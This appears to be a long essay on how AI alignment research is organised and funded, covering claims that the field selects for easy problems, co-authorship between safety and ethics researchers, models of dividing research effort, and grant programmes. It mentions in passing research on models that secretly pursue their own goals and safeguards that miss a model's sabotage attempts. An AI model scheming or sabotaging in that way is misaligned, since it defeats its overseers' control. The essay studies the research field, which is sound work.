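The speed at which alignment papers become famous fits the second possibility. Emergent misalignment drew a stream of follow-up work within months, closer to the pattern in fields with 100,000 papers a year than to the nine-year climb in small ones. But the nine-year figure is for papers from 1980, and online preprints now help research spread faster, so I consider this weak evidence.

 

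A more direct test would be to list the 50 most-cited safety papers each year and see how many stay on the list. The results would be noisy because the field has so few years of substantial output, but the test would be easy to run.

### The argument that the field selects for easy problems

Citations only show which papers people notice. A more serious worry is that growth has changed which problems people work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the theorist John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to the drunk who searches for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is doing this and tries to explain why.

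The explanation is mostly selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when something has tampered with the evidence people can see. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He produces modest but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

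Funders can easily see whether a researcher has results, but not whether those results will help with much more powerful systems. Across a field, this leaves most people working on tractable problems whether or not those problems matter, even if nobody makes a bad decision. Wentworth accepts that, under this model, the tractable problems could turn out to be the right ones.

Wentworth adds two other pressures. The head of an AI company who wants a safety strategy will tend to choose the theory most compatible with building powerful AI quickly. Researchers flinch away from a problem when they can't see how to start, then find a reason why an easier version is worth doing.

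Wentworth argues that recruitment makes all of this worse, because the field has mostly recruited through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth thinks people need roughly the skill of a physics PhD to see how to start on the hard problems, and proposes recruiting such people and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

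Selection alone can concentrate a field on tractable problems. Suppose that 100 people enter each year, half to work on tractable problems and half on hard ones. Each year, 80% of the people on tractable problems stay on them, but only 30% of the people on hard problems do. The field then settles at 250 people on tractable problems and 71 on hard ones, so 78% work on tractable problems even though newcomers were evenly split.

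With 1,000 entrants a year, the percentages would be the same, and ten times as many people would be working on hard problems. If the number of entrants doubled every year, only 59% would be on tractable problems, because most people would have arrived too recently for selection to affect them. So selection can explain why a field is lopsided, but growth makes it more lopsided only if the newcomers differ from the people who came before or crowd them out.

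### What the replies get right

Wentworth's claim about recruitment looks wrong for MATS, the largest fellowship. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* reported that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. About half were students of any kind, and the other half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers group 80,000 Hours. Other routes into the field may depend more on student clubs, and professionals can avoid hard problems too.

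Another reply is that theorists don't agree on what the hard problems are. Paul Christiano once responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list with 27 points of disagreement. If most such lists are wrong, a researcher who refuses to be distracted from the "core" may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The same commenter thinks this kind of stubbornness has done about as much damage as choosing problems because they are easy to work on, and says that many of the leading agendas of 2018 have seen little progress.

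The field was much smaller in 2018, and theory was a much larger part of it. If progress on the hard problems was already slow then, the later arrival of many experimental researchers can't be the main reason they are still unsolved. MIRI's record supports the same conclusion. Still, the same people might have got further by now with more patience.

The strongest defence of experimental work came from a commenter who sees the history in the opposite way to Wentworth. The commenter described early theory as "a castle in the clouds", built on loose analogies and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. In this account, alignment research only became grounded when people started to experiment on real models, and its biggest mistake was to wait so long. Someone else answered that mathematicians routinely study what happens as a quantity goes to infinity, and that theorists had studied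 what goes wrong when you treat an AI system as separate from its surroundings. Both points seem fair, but neither shows whether the theory was useful.

Alice may also be wrong to give up. A commenter objected that nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge or debate must fail. There are arguments that particular methods fail in the worst case, but a messy combination of methods might still work. If Alice stops at the first serious obstacle, she may be flinching, the mistake Wentworth attributes to Carol, another imaginary researcher.

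Later reviews of the post were split. One reviewer, crediting Leo Gao with the point, wrote that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, alignment may be fairly normal. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just people sensibly working on problems where they can make progress. Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful, but objected that people can do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

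Wentworth's argument holds up best on short grants. A junior researcher in the discussion said that short-term grants had delayed their own decision to stop producing papers, and that almost everyone at that stage has an incentive to continue for longer than they should. A commenter who defended MATS also wanted longer, unconditional funding so that some fellows could explore for one or two years. Others suggested publishing failed attempts, so that Alice could show a funder something for her months of work and the next person could avoid repeating the same attempts.

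### Is anyone working on superintelligence?

*PSA*, a 2026 post by two people who work on AI safety, makes a similar but narrower complaint, that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The two had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did.

The only exceptions they list are ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They describe most of the rest of the community as doing indirect work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, AI control, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour.

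The two, neither of whom works on alignment by their own definition, later softened this considerably. They added a note calling the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and the post very quick. They said that much of the other work also aims at aligned superintelligence, though less directly, that they weren't calling this a mistake, and that they weren't confident about where to draw the line.

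In a reply under the post, a commenter estimated that probably a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including interpretability, research on how training generalises, and methods for supervising difficult work. This is an impression, not a count, but it would be a large part of the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese found in 2025. The commenter agreed that the field underrates methods that would work at any level of capability, and praised ARC's work on them, but thought dismissing incremental progress would be a huge mistake.

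This mixes up two goals. One is to find a method that works for AI systems of any ability, and the other is to find one that needs to work only on the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. Another commenter pointed out that the second goal might be much easier and might be enough. The same commenter noted that the list includes debate, which isn't expected to work at every level of ability, but leaves out a lot of similar research on current models.

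The number of people working on the problem depends almost entirely on whether lessons from today's models will carry over. If they do, the number is in the hundreds, but if they don't, the two authors are roughly right and most of the field's growth has gone into something else. One commenter made the starkest pessimistic case, arguing that the only way to experiment on a superintelligent system is to build it, and by then it may be too late.

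People who agree that the field neglects the real problem can also disagree completely about what that problem is. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* is "really skeptical" of Christiano's mathematical research, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments. ARC, which does this research, comes first on the list in *PSA*. A funder trying to satisfy both complaints would have to support nearly opposite kinds of work.

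### A shared culture

A field could cover many topics and still consist of people who read the same forums, know each other and share the same blind spots. Whether a field is narrow in this way is a separate question from whether its members work on easy problems.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their example is a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce risks from AI, and keeps reading papers from the same forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on their account and says this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

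The study describes one community without comparing it in depth with others. Most scientific fields have their own meetings, prizes and career paths, so the study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. It also got little response from the people it describes. When someone shared the abstract on LessWrong, the three comments were about its readability and who had written it.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

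In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. Safety researchers have tended to study loss of control and other technical failures, while ethics researchers have tended to study bias, accountability and present harms.

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search and then a language model reduced these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. The researchers scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and used these scores to classify the papers' authors. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

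Their main result is that 83.1% of links join two people on the same side, a measure they call homophily. This figure means little without the percentage expected by chance, and they report only that the difference from chance is statistically significant.

The chance level follows from their other figures. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay on their own side. These fit the overall 83.1% only if safety researchers account for about 55% of all the ends of links. If people kept the same number of collaborators but ignored the two labels, the expected share would be

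$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 \approx 0.51$$

The gap between 83% and about 51% makes the separation look stronger than it is, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also makes both look more like safety researchers.

Suppose that everyone has three papers, that each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and that each person gets the label of the majority. Two people who share one paper would have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody had any preference about collaborators. Many authors in the real data have only two papers, so the effect could be larger. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random for one of their tests, which removes this effect from the shuffled data but leaves it in the real data they are compared with.

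The headline figure also doesn't show how many people do both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had worked on both safety and ethics, 27% only on safety and 22% only on ethics. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 83.1% figure must therefore depend on assigning some of the mixed authors to a side.

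They also claim that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowers this only to 86.4%, so nearly all of the effect would appear in any network where a few people have very many co-authors.

The evidence on distance is better, though the gap is modest. 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. For pairs of ethics researchers the figure is 15.0%, so ethics researchers are slightly more scattered among themselves than cut off from safety researchers. At seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and same-side pairs is no longer statistically significant.

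Safety and ethics researchers probably collaborate less than chance would predict, but not by as much as the 83% figure implies. The study combines six years of data, so it doesn't show whether growth has widened the gap. It also can't show whether the two groups read each other's work without writing papers together.

Whether this division is between two fields or within one depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that safety research is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring algorithms. They argue that this view is in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

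### What the field gained and lost outside universities

The field has a separate culture partly because universities didn't want it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, saying that until recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Building their own forums, fellowships and non-profits let researchers start without waiting for academic approval, which might have taken another decade.

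The other gain was speed, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is slow when new models appear constantly. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor, and some reviewers now have ChatGPT do it for them. A detailed forum discussion may well catch more mistakes than a poor review.

The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with the mainstream literature and so reinvent its methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper treats the risk as serious, but raises the concern that a small, close group of researchers who expect to find such behaviour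 may read too much into what they see.

Hiring and publishing habits can preserve this closeness as the field grows. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. In 2023, Krueger wrote that one reason safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing at the usual conferences was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

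Internal review creates a different problem for company researchers. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but they describe a way of narrowing research that would not show up in a list of publications.

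Growth is also bringing in people from outside the circle, who now seem to write most of the safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences. Many of them have probably never lived in Berkeley or had a grant from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's description fits the organised core of the field much better than it fits most people now publishing on safety.

### Three kinds of breadth

Whether the field has become broader depends on whether "broader" means more topics, researchers spread more evenly across them, or more independent assumptions.

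The number of topics has grown. Nine safety papers in 2019 could cover nine topics at most, and the conference papers since then cover 17. AI control and emergent misalignment weren't established subjects in 2019. Even a small topic can gain people while its share of the field shrinks, so its growth is easy to miss in percentages.

Evenness is a different matter. A common way to measure it is to calculate the effective number of topics,

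$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic $i$. If 17 topics had equal shares, the answer would be 17, and if one topic had nearly everything, it would be close to 1. For the 2,328 safety papers in the July 2026 dataset, it is about 6. Silva and Oduro's counts give about 5. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming account for 73% of the papers in the July dataset.

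These figures depend on the choice of topic boundaries. Merging adversarial robustness with red-teaming, which overlap a lot, lowers the first figure from 6.1 to 5.1. The figures also combine several years, so they can't show whether effort has become more or less evenly spread across topics. They leave out work published outside conferences, which includes much of the work in small areas such as AI control. Even so, counting topics makes the field look about three times as broad as the distribution of conference papers does.

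Independence is the hardest to measure and may matter most. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training are separate topics, but much of the work on all three assumes that findings from current language models will apply to far more capable ones. If that assumption is false, much of this work could fail together. A much smaller field could be less vulnerable to this risk if half of its members worked from a different assumption.

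Newcomers don't automatically bring different assumptions. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises Richard Ngo's view that science advances by developing new concepts, and that recruits took up machine learning's concepts instead of alignment's. If Ngo is right, a machine-learning researcher who moves into safety may increase the number of independent researchers without adding a new way of thinking about the problem. Someone from AI ethics, or one of Wentworth's physicists, might add more, though they might also spend their first year repeating mistakes the field has already made.

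Co-authorship, shared funders and shared forums are only rough signs of shared assumptions, since researchers can disagree with their friends or make the same mistake as people they have never met. A more informative approach would be to ask the people behind each research agenda what would have to be true for it to work, then count how many agendas depend on the same answer. Arb Research already records which problem each agenda is meant to solve, so it could include a version of this in its next annual review.

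## How should researchers and grants be spread over rival approaches?

Spreading researchers over approaches that rest on different assumptions protects a field if some of those assumptions turn out to be wrong, but it leaves fewer people working on the approach that looks most promising. Philosophers of science have built simple models of this trade-off.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees the X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. They never find the structure, because only the toy models could have revealed it.

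Each chemist chose sensibly, but the overall result was bad because one more person adds almost nothing when many already use X-rays, and might add a lot to the neglected method. Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proof that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from them, even if they were being unreasonable.

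Kitcher models this with a "return function", the probability that an approach succeeds if $n$ people work on it. One version is $p(1 - e^{-kn})$, where $p$ is the chance of success with unlimited people and $k$ is how quickly the chance rises toward $p$ as people are added.

### An example with 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, with these chances of success:

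$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/20}) \qquad P_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-n/20})$$

A is twice as likely to succeed as B with the same number of people. If all 100 people work on A, its chance of success is 0.60. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, A's chance falls to 0.57 and B's rises from 0 to 0.26. The chance that at least one approach works then depends on how correlated their successes are.

| Relation between the approaches | All 100 on A | 60 on A, 40 on B |
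|---|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| They succeed independently | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B can succeed only where A does | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the last case, B is useless as a hedge, and the field has wasted the work of 40 people on it. So spreading researchers over rival approaches helps only when those approaches can fail for different reasons.

Kitcher's calculations use the case in the top row, which is the most favourable to dividing the work. He says this only simplifies the algebra and that similar conclusions follow without it. They do if the approaches are independent, but the bottom row shows that they don't always.

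Some overlap does little harm, though. With the numbers above, the 60/40 split beats putting everyone on A unless A would also succeed in at least 90% of the cases where B does. A smaller hedge is worthwhile even with more overlap. Moving one person from A to B lowers A's chance of success by 0.0002 and raises B's by 0.015, because A already has far more people than it can use well.

The split also doesn't need to be exact. If the approaches are independent, the best number of people on A is about 62, but anything from 50 to 80 gives a chance of success of at least 0.66. Funders can't estimate these probabilities accurately, but they can still avoid the serious mistake of assigning nobody to B.

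A very small field should concentrate. In Kitcher's favourable case, the best number to put on A out of $N$ researchers is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_A - \ln p_B}{2k}$$

which comes to 57 out of 100 here. But with fewer than 14 researchers, the formula puts everyone on A. These numbers are invented, so 14 isn't a real threshold for alignment research, but a few people starting a field have much less reason to spread out than several hundred do.

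Kitcher also has a model for choosing between two incompatible theories when exactly one is true. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their probabilities, and let $p$ be the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. If everyone backs the same theory, the community gains $u_1$ if it's true and loses $u_1$ if it's false. If people divide their work and this settles the question, the community gains a smaller amount, $u_2$. When there are enough people to give both theories a proper chance, dividing is better if

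$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

One example is the dispute over whether lessons from current language models will carry over to far more capable ones. Suppose there's a 70% chance that they will, that $p$ is 0.6, and that $u_2$ is 80% of $u_1$. The left side is then 0.48 and the right side 0.40 (in units of $u_1$), so some people should work on the assumption that they won't. At 80% confidence the right side rises to 0.60, and in the model everyone should work on the likelier view. This result depends heavily on the assumption that backing a false theory does no more harm than backing a true one does good, which seems wrong if the harm might be a catastrophe.

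### Can competition for credit divide the work?

Nobody is in a position to tell 100 researchers what to work on, but Kitcher suggests that their own ambition might spread them across rival approaches. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful approach is equally likely to be that person. A crowded approach then becomes less attractive, because its chance of success is divided among more people.

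In the example, someone who leaves 99 colleagues on A to work alone on B raises their own chance of the prize from 0.6% to 1.5%. More people follow until 72 are on A and 28 are on B, at which point nobody gains by switching. This split gives a 68% chance of success if the approaches are independent, almost as high as the best possible split would give. As a group, selfish researchers would do better than conscientious ones who all choose the approach most likely to be right.

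Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to what society gained from the first, as when two teams discover the structure of the same molecule. Even so, the rule looks unfair to someone who finishes a week later.

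That condition fits alignment research rather badly. Suppose a safeguard misses 10% of a model's attempts at sabotage, and another team invents a different safeguard with the same failure rate. If the two fail independently, using both cuts the misses to 1%. A reward system that gives the second team almost no credit would discourage people from developing such additional safeguards.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule also systematically discourages researchers from replicating other people's results, so its benefits depend on published findings being more reliable than they often are. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, which can disadvantage some people however good their work is.

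The models also assume researchers know far more than they do. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. Both had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. They used a reward scheme Strevens had studied, in which each scientist is rewarded according to how much they add to a project's chance of success. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most chose the harder project, as they should have.

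Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see on a map where distance stood for difficulty of communication and could reach about 24 units. When scientists could see only 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists in the models also divided themselves poorly between projects when they disagreed about a project's chances.

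Alignment researchers can see a lot of each other's work on forums and in preprints, but not the work that companies keep internal. An outside group may avoid a problem because it assumes a company has already covered it, or spend a year on something a company abandoned without announcing it. A list of unsuccessful and unpublished projects might improve the division of labour more than another prize would.

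### Can researchers share results too quickly?

People who know what their colleagues are working on usually also know what they have found. Zollman argues in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that knowing each other's results can make a community give up on a good idea too early.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it, while the others keep using the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one. By chance, both tests give mildly unfavorable results, each of which had probability 0.6 if the new treatment was worse and 0.4 if it was better.

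If all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls from 66% to 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so the mistake is never discovered. If that researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have fallen to 56%, and they would have run another test. Two unlucky results like these would occur together 16% of the time.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in which each person sees only their neighbours' results. Groups arranged in a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, found the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. Across all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections also tended to be slower and more reliable.

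News of a disappointing result nearly always reaches everyone in a small field, so a single one could lead all alignment researchers to abandon a good approach. Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, and other groups could have given up on them too. Instead, OpenAI's researchers soon used them to find the "toxic persona" feature. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many good ideas the field has dropped after a bad first test.

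However, the effect holds under a much narrower range of conditions than Zollman first believed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. In the original, the old option worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new option's success rate to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

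Larger groups also benefited less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.1% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring reached it every time but took 1,977 rounds. If there's a deadline, as there may be for making powerful AI safe, hardly anyone would choose the ring.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a question is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round produces little data. Some alignment questions may well meet these conditions. An approach might have only ten people working on it, and it's often unclear what would count as evidence that a method will work on more capable systems. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody really knows which real communities the models describe.

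They also point out that there are better remedies than hiding some of the data, which is an odd solution when good data are scarce. A community can have a few stubborn people keep testing the unpopular option, or it can agree on how much evidence it needs before dropping an option. Another version of the model supports this, because well-connected groups do better than sparsely connected ones when researchers regularly try the option they think is worse.

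Researchers can also be too stubborn. According to Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, either limited communication or extreme initial beliefs can keep an alternative alive long enough to test it properly, but with both, the group never agrees. A field whose factions have firm convictions and ignore each other's work should probably worry more about never agreeing than about agreeing too soon.

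Experiments with real people give some support to the general idea. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews several in which groups searched a large space of possible solutions. Restricting what members could see sometimes improved the group's result by making people try more different things. The review also calls exploration a public good, because the person who tries the unpopular option bears the burden and everybody else gets the information. A grant can compensate that person, so a funder can keep an alternative going without restricting communication.

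### Large grants, small grants and lotteries

A funder who accepts the case for variety still has to decide how much to give each researcher and how long to wait for results. The best-known study of how long to wait is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others who relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

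The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects. It appoints investigators for five years, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a project described in advance, and are hard to renew without results. The study followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and weighted the second group to resemble the first.

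The Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. More hits and more flops are what you would expect if the programme encouraged people to take risks, and are hard to explain if Howard Hughes had simply picked better scientists.

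Still, Howard Hughes investigators got money, prestige and freedom along with the patience, and the study can't separate the effects of each. They were already among the best biologists of their generation, so giving the same freedom to someone who has just finished a fellowship might produce fewer breakthroughs and just as many flops.

Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie's *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) compared the funding of individual Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with their papers, citations, most-cited paper and number of highly cited papers over four years. Better-funded researchers had only slightly more impact, and impact per dollar was lower for those with large grants. Researchers whose funding increased didn't reliably do better afterwards.

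If impact grows with the square root of a grant, doubling one person's grant multiplies their impact by 1.4, while giving the extra money to a second, equally good person doubles the total impact. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders should aim for diversity rather than "excellence".

Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely for *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020). Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and in many of the empirical studies, returns levelled off or diminished as grants got larger.

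Alignment funders should be careful about applying these results to their own grants. Canadian professors get their salaries from their universities, so a small grant can pay for students and equipment. A grant to an independent alignment researcher often has to cover rent as well. If halving that grant means the money runs out after six months, more than half of the research may be lost. The studies also mostly count papers and citations, which are a poor guide to whether alignment research will make a system safer.

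Some funders have started to use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and then draw winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000, which are for unusual ideas. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, and of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant.

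The argument for a lottery is that reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but can't reliably rank the good ones. If they also share the same assumptions, they'll tend to score an unfamiliar approach slightly below the cut-off every time, and a draw gives it a chance. Review scores are still informative, even among funded projects. Across more than 130,000 NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. A lottery over every eligible proposal would discard that information. A lottery among proposals near the cut-off loses much less of it, and also lets researchers measure the effect of a grant by fairly comparing proposals that won the draw with those that lost.

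There is little evidence yet that lotteries lead to better research. The strongest reason to use one is probably that it saves reviewers' time, and reviewers are scarce in AI safety.

### Three alignment grant programmes

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large grant competition for AI safety. Elon Musk had given it $10 million, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. The Institute received nearly 300 applications and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre.

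Several recipients later did important work. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* the following year and thanked the Institute for its support. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans also won grants, well before they helped write the papers on RLHF and emergent misalignment. This looks like a good return on small grants, but Russell was already one of the most famous people in AI, and all three might have found other money. These names are also easier to remember than most of the other projects.

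In December 2023, OpenAI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program offering grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, non-profits and individuals. The money could pay for between five and a hundred projects. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

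OpenAI's grants were a sensible way to attract newcomers with unfamiliar ideas, though the company had chosen the broad research directions. There seems to be no public evaluation of what the grants produced. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team five months after announcing them, which probably made them harder to follow up.

The newest and largest of the three programmes is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the total had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

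Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was about three times as large. But all 60 grants together come to less than half of the £59 million that ARIA, another British agency, set aside for one programme, Safeguarded AI, which pursues mathematical guarantees of safety.

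The portfolio looks unusually varied. It includes economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. The non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. If the economics turned out to be irrelevant to real AI systems, we would learn very little about whether the physics will work.

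The programme also covers two kinds of work that could fail for different reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists research on how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it tries to, and on how to design one that doesn't try. Success on the first would still be useful if everyone failed on the second.

The judges may be less varied than the projects. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, also sits on the programme's advisory board, along with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and a Google DeepMind scientist. In a field this small, expert judges with no connection to any applicant would be hard to find. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, which is a useful safeguard.

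OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the coalition's funding. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, says the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Depending on OpenAI's money makes a team slightly less independent of the company.

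The Alignment Project pays researchers more like the NIH does than like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Applicants need defined objectives and tangible outputs, and are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. This protects taxpayers, but it suits an established university better than a three-person non-profit without reserves, and it discourages researchers from changing direction when they discover something unexpected. But each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with an expert, which should help applicants who are new to the field.

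The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions. Reviewers probably couldn't judge 800 proposals carefully in that time, so the first stage probably favoured ideas they could understand quickly. The later choice of 60 projects from 101 would have suited a partial lottery better. The Institute could, for example, have funded the best 40 and drawn the other 20 at random.

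It's too early to judge the results, since the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants only in February 2026. Each team has to submit a final evaluation report, and publishing these, including those on failed projects, would help other funders. In February, the government promised another round for the summer. The Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher whose idea needs five years can't plan around funding this irregular.

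### When to concentrate

The example with 100 researchers assumed that the first person on an approach helps the most. That's reasonable for a mathematical idea, but not for a project that needs a computing cluster, a large model and several engineers before anyone can run the first experiment. Kitcher has another return function for this case. If an approach needs $M$ people to reach its full chance of success, $p$, then with fewer people its chance is

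$$P(n) = p\,\frac{3n^2 - 2n^3/M}{M^2}$$

This rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as $n$ approaches $M$. Suppose A and B are independent and have the same maximum chances as before, 0.6 and 0.3. If each needs 40 people, a field of 100 can fully staff both and has a 0.72 chance of success. If each needs all 100, a 60/40 split gives a 0.45 chance, compared with 0.60 from putting everyone on A. Spreading money over projects that are all too small to work is worse than funding one large project.

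Fixed costs also weaken the effect of competition for credit. When each approach needs 40 people, a researcher who leaves approach A to work alone on B has about a 0.06% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying. Nobody will move alone, even though the field would benefit if 40 people moved. But if 20 people move together, each has a 0.75% chance. Kitcher's solution is to have a laboratory director who can take a whole group in a new direction, which is an argument for academic hierarchy.

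A large grant can also let a group work on something new together, as Redwood Research's early funding of almost $27 million did. Twenty-seven grants of $1 million to separate people might have produced more ideas, but probably not a tested set of safeguards. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is a much larger bet of the same kind.

Fixed costs vary by experiment. Dozens of groups could have afforded to try different versions of the 2017 experiments on RLHF, but not of the 2022 work on constitutional AI. Theory and conceptual work need little besides salaries, and fine-tuning small open models is cheap. For these, the Canadian evidence for many modest grants seems reasonably relevant, as long as each grant pays a living wage for long enough to finish something. Studying how a frontier model's goals change during training costs much more, and if the money were split into ten small grants,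 each would probably be too small to start a project.

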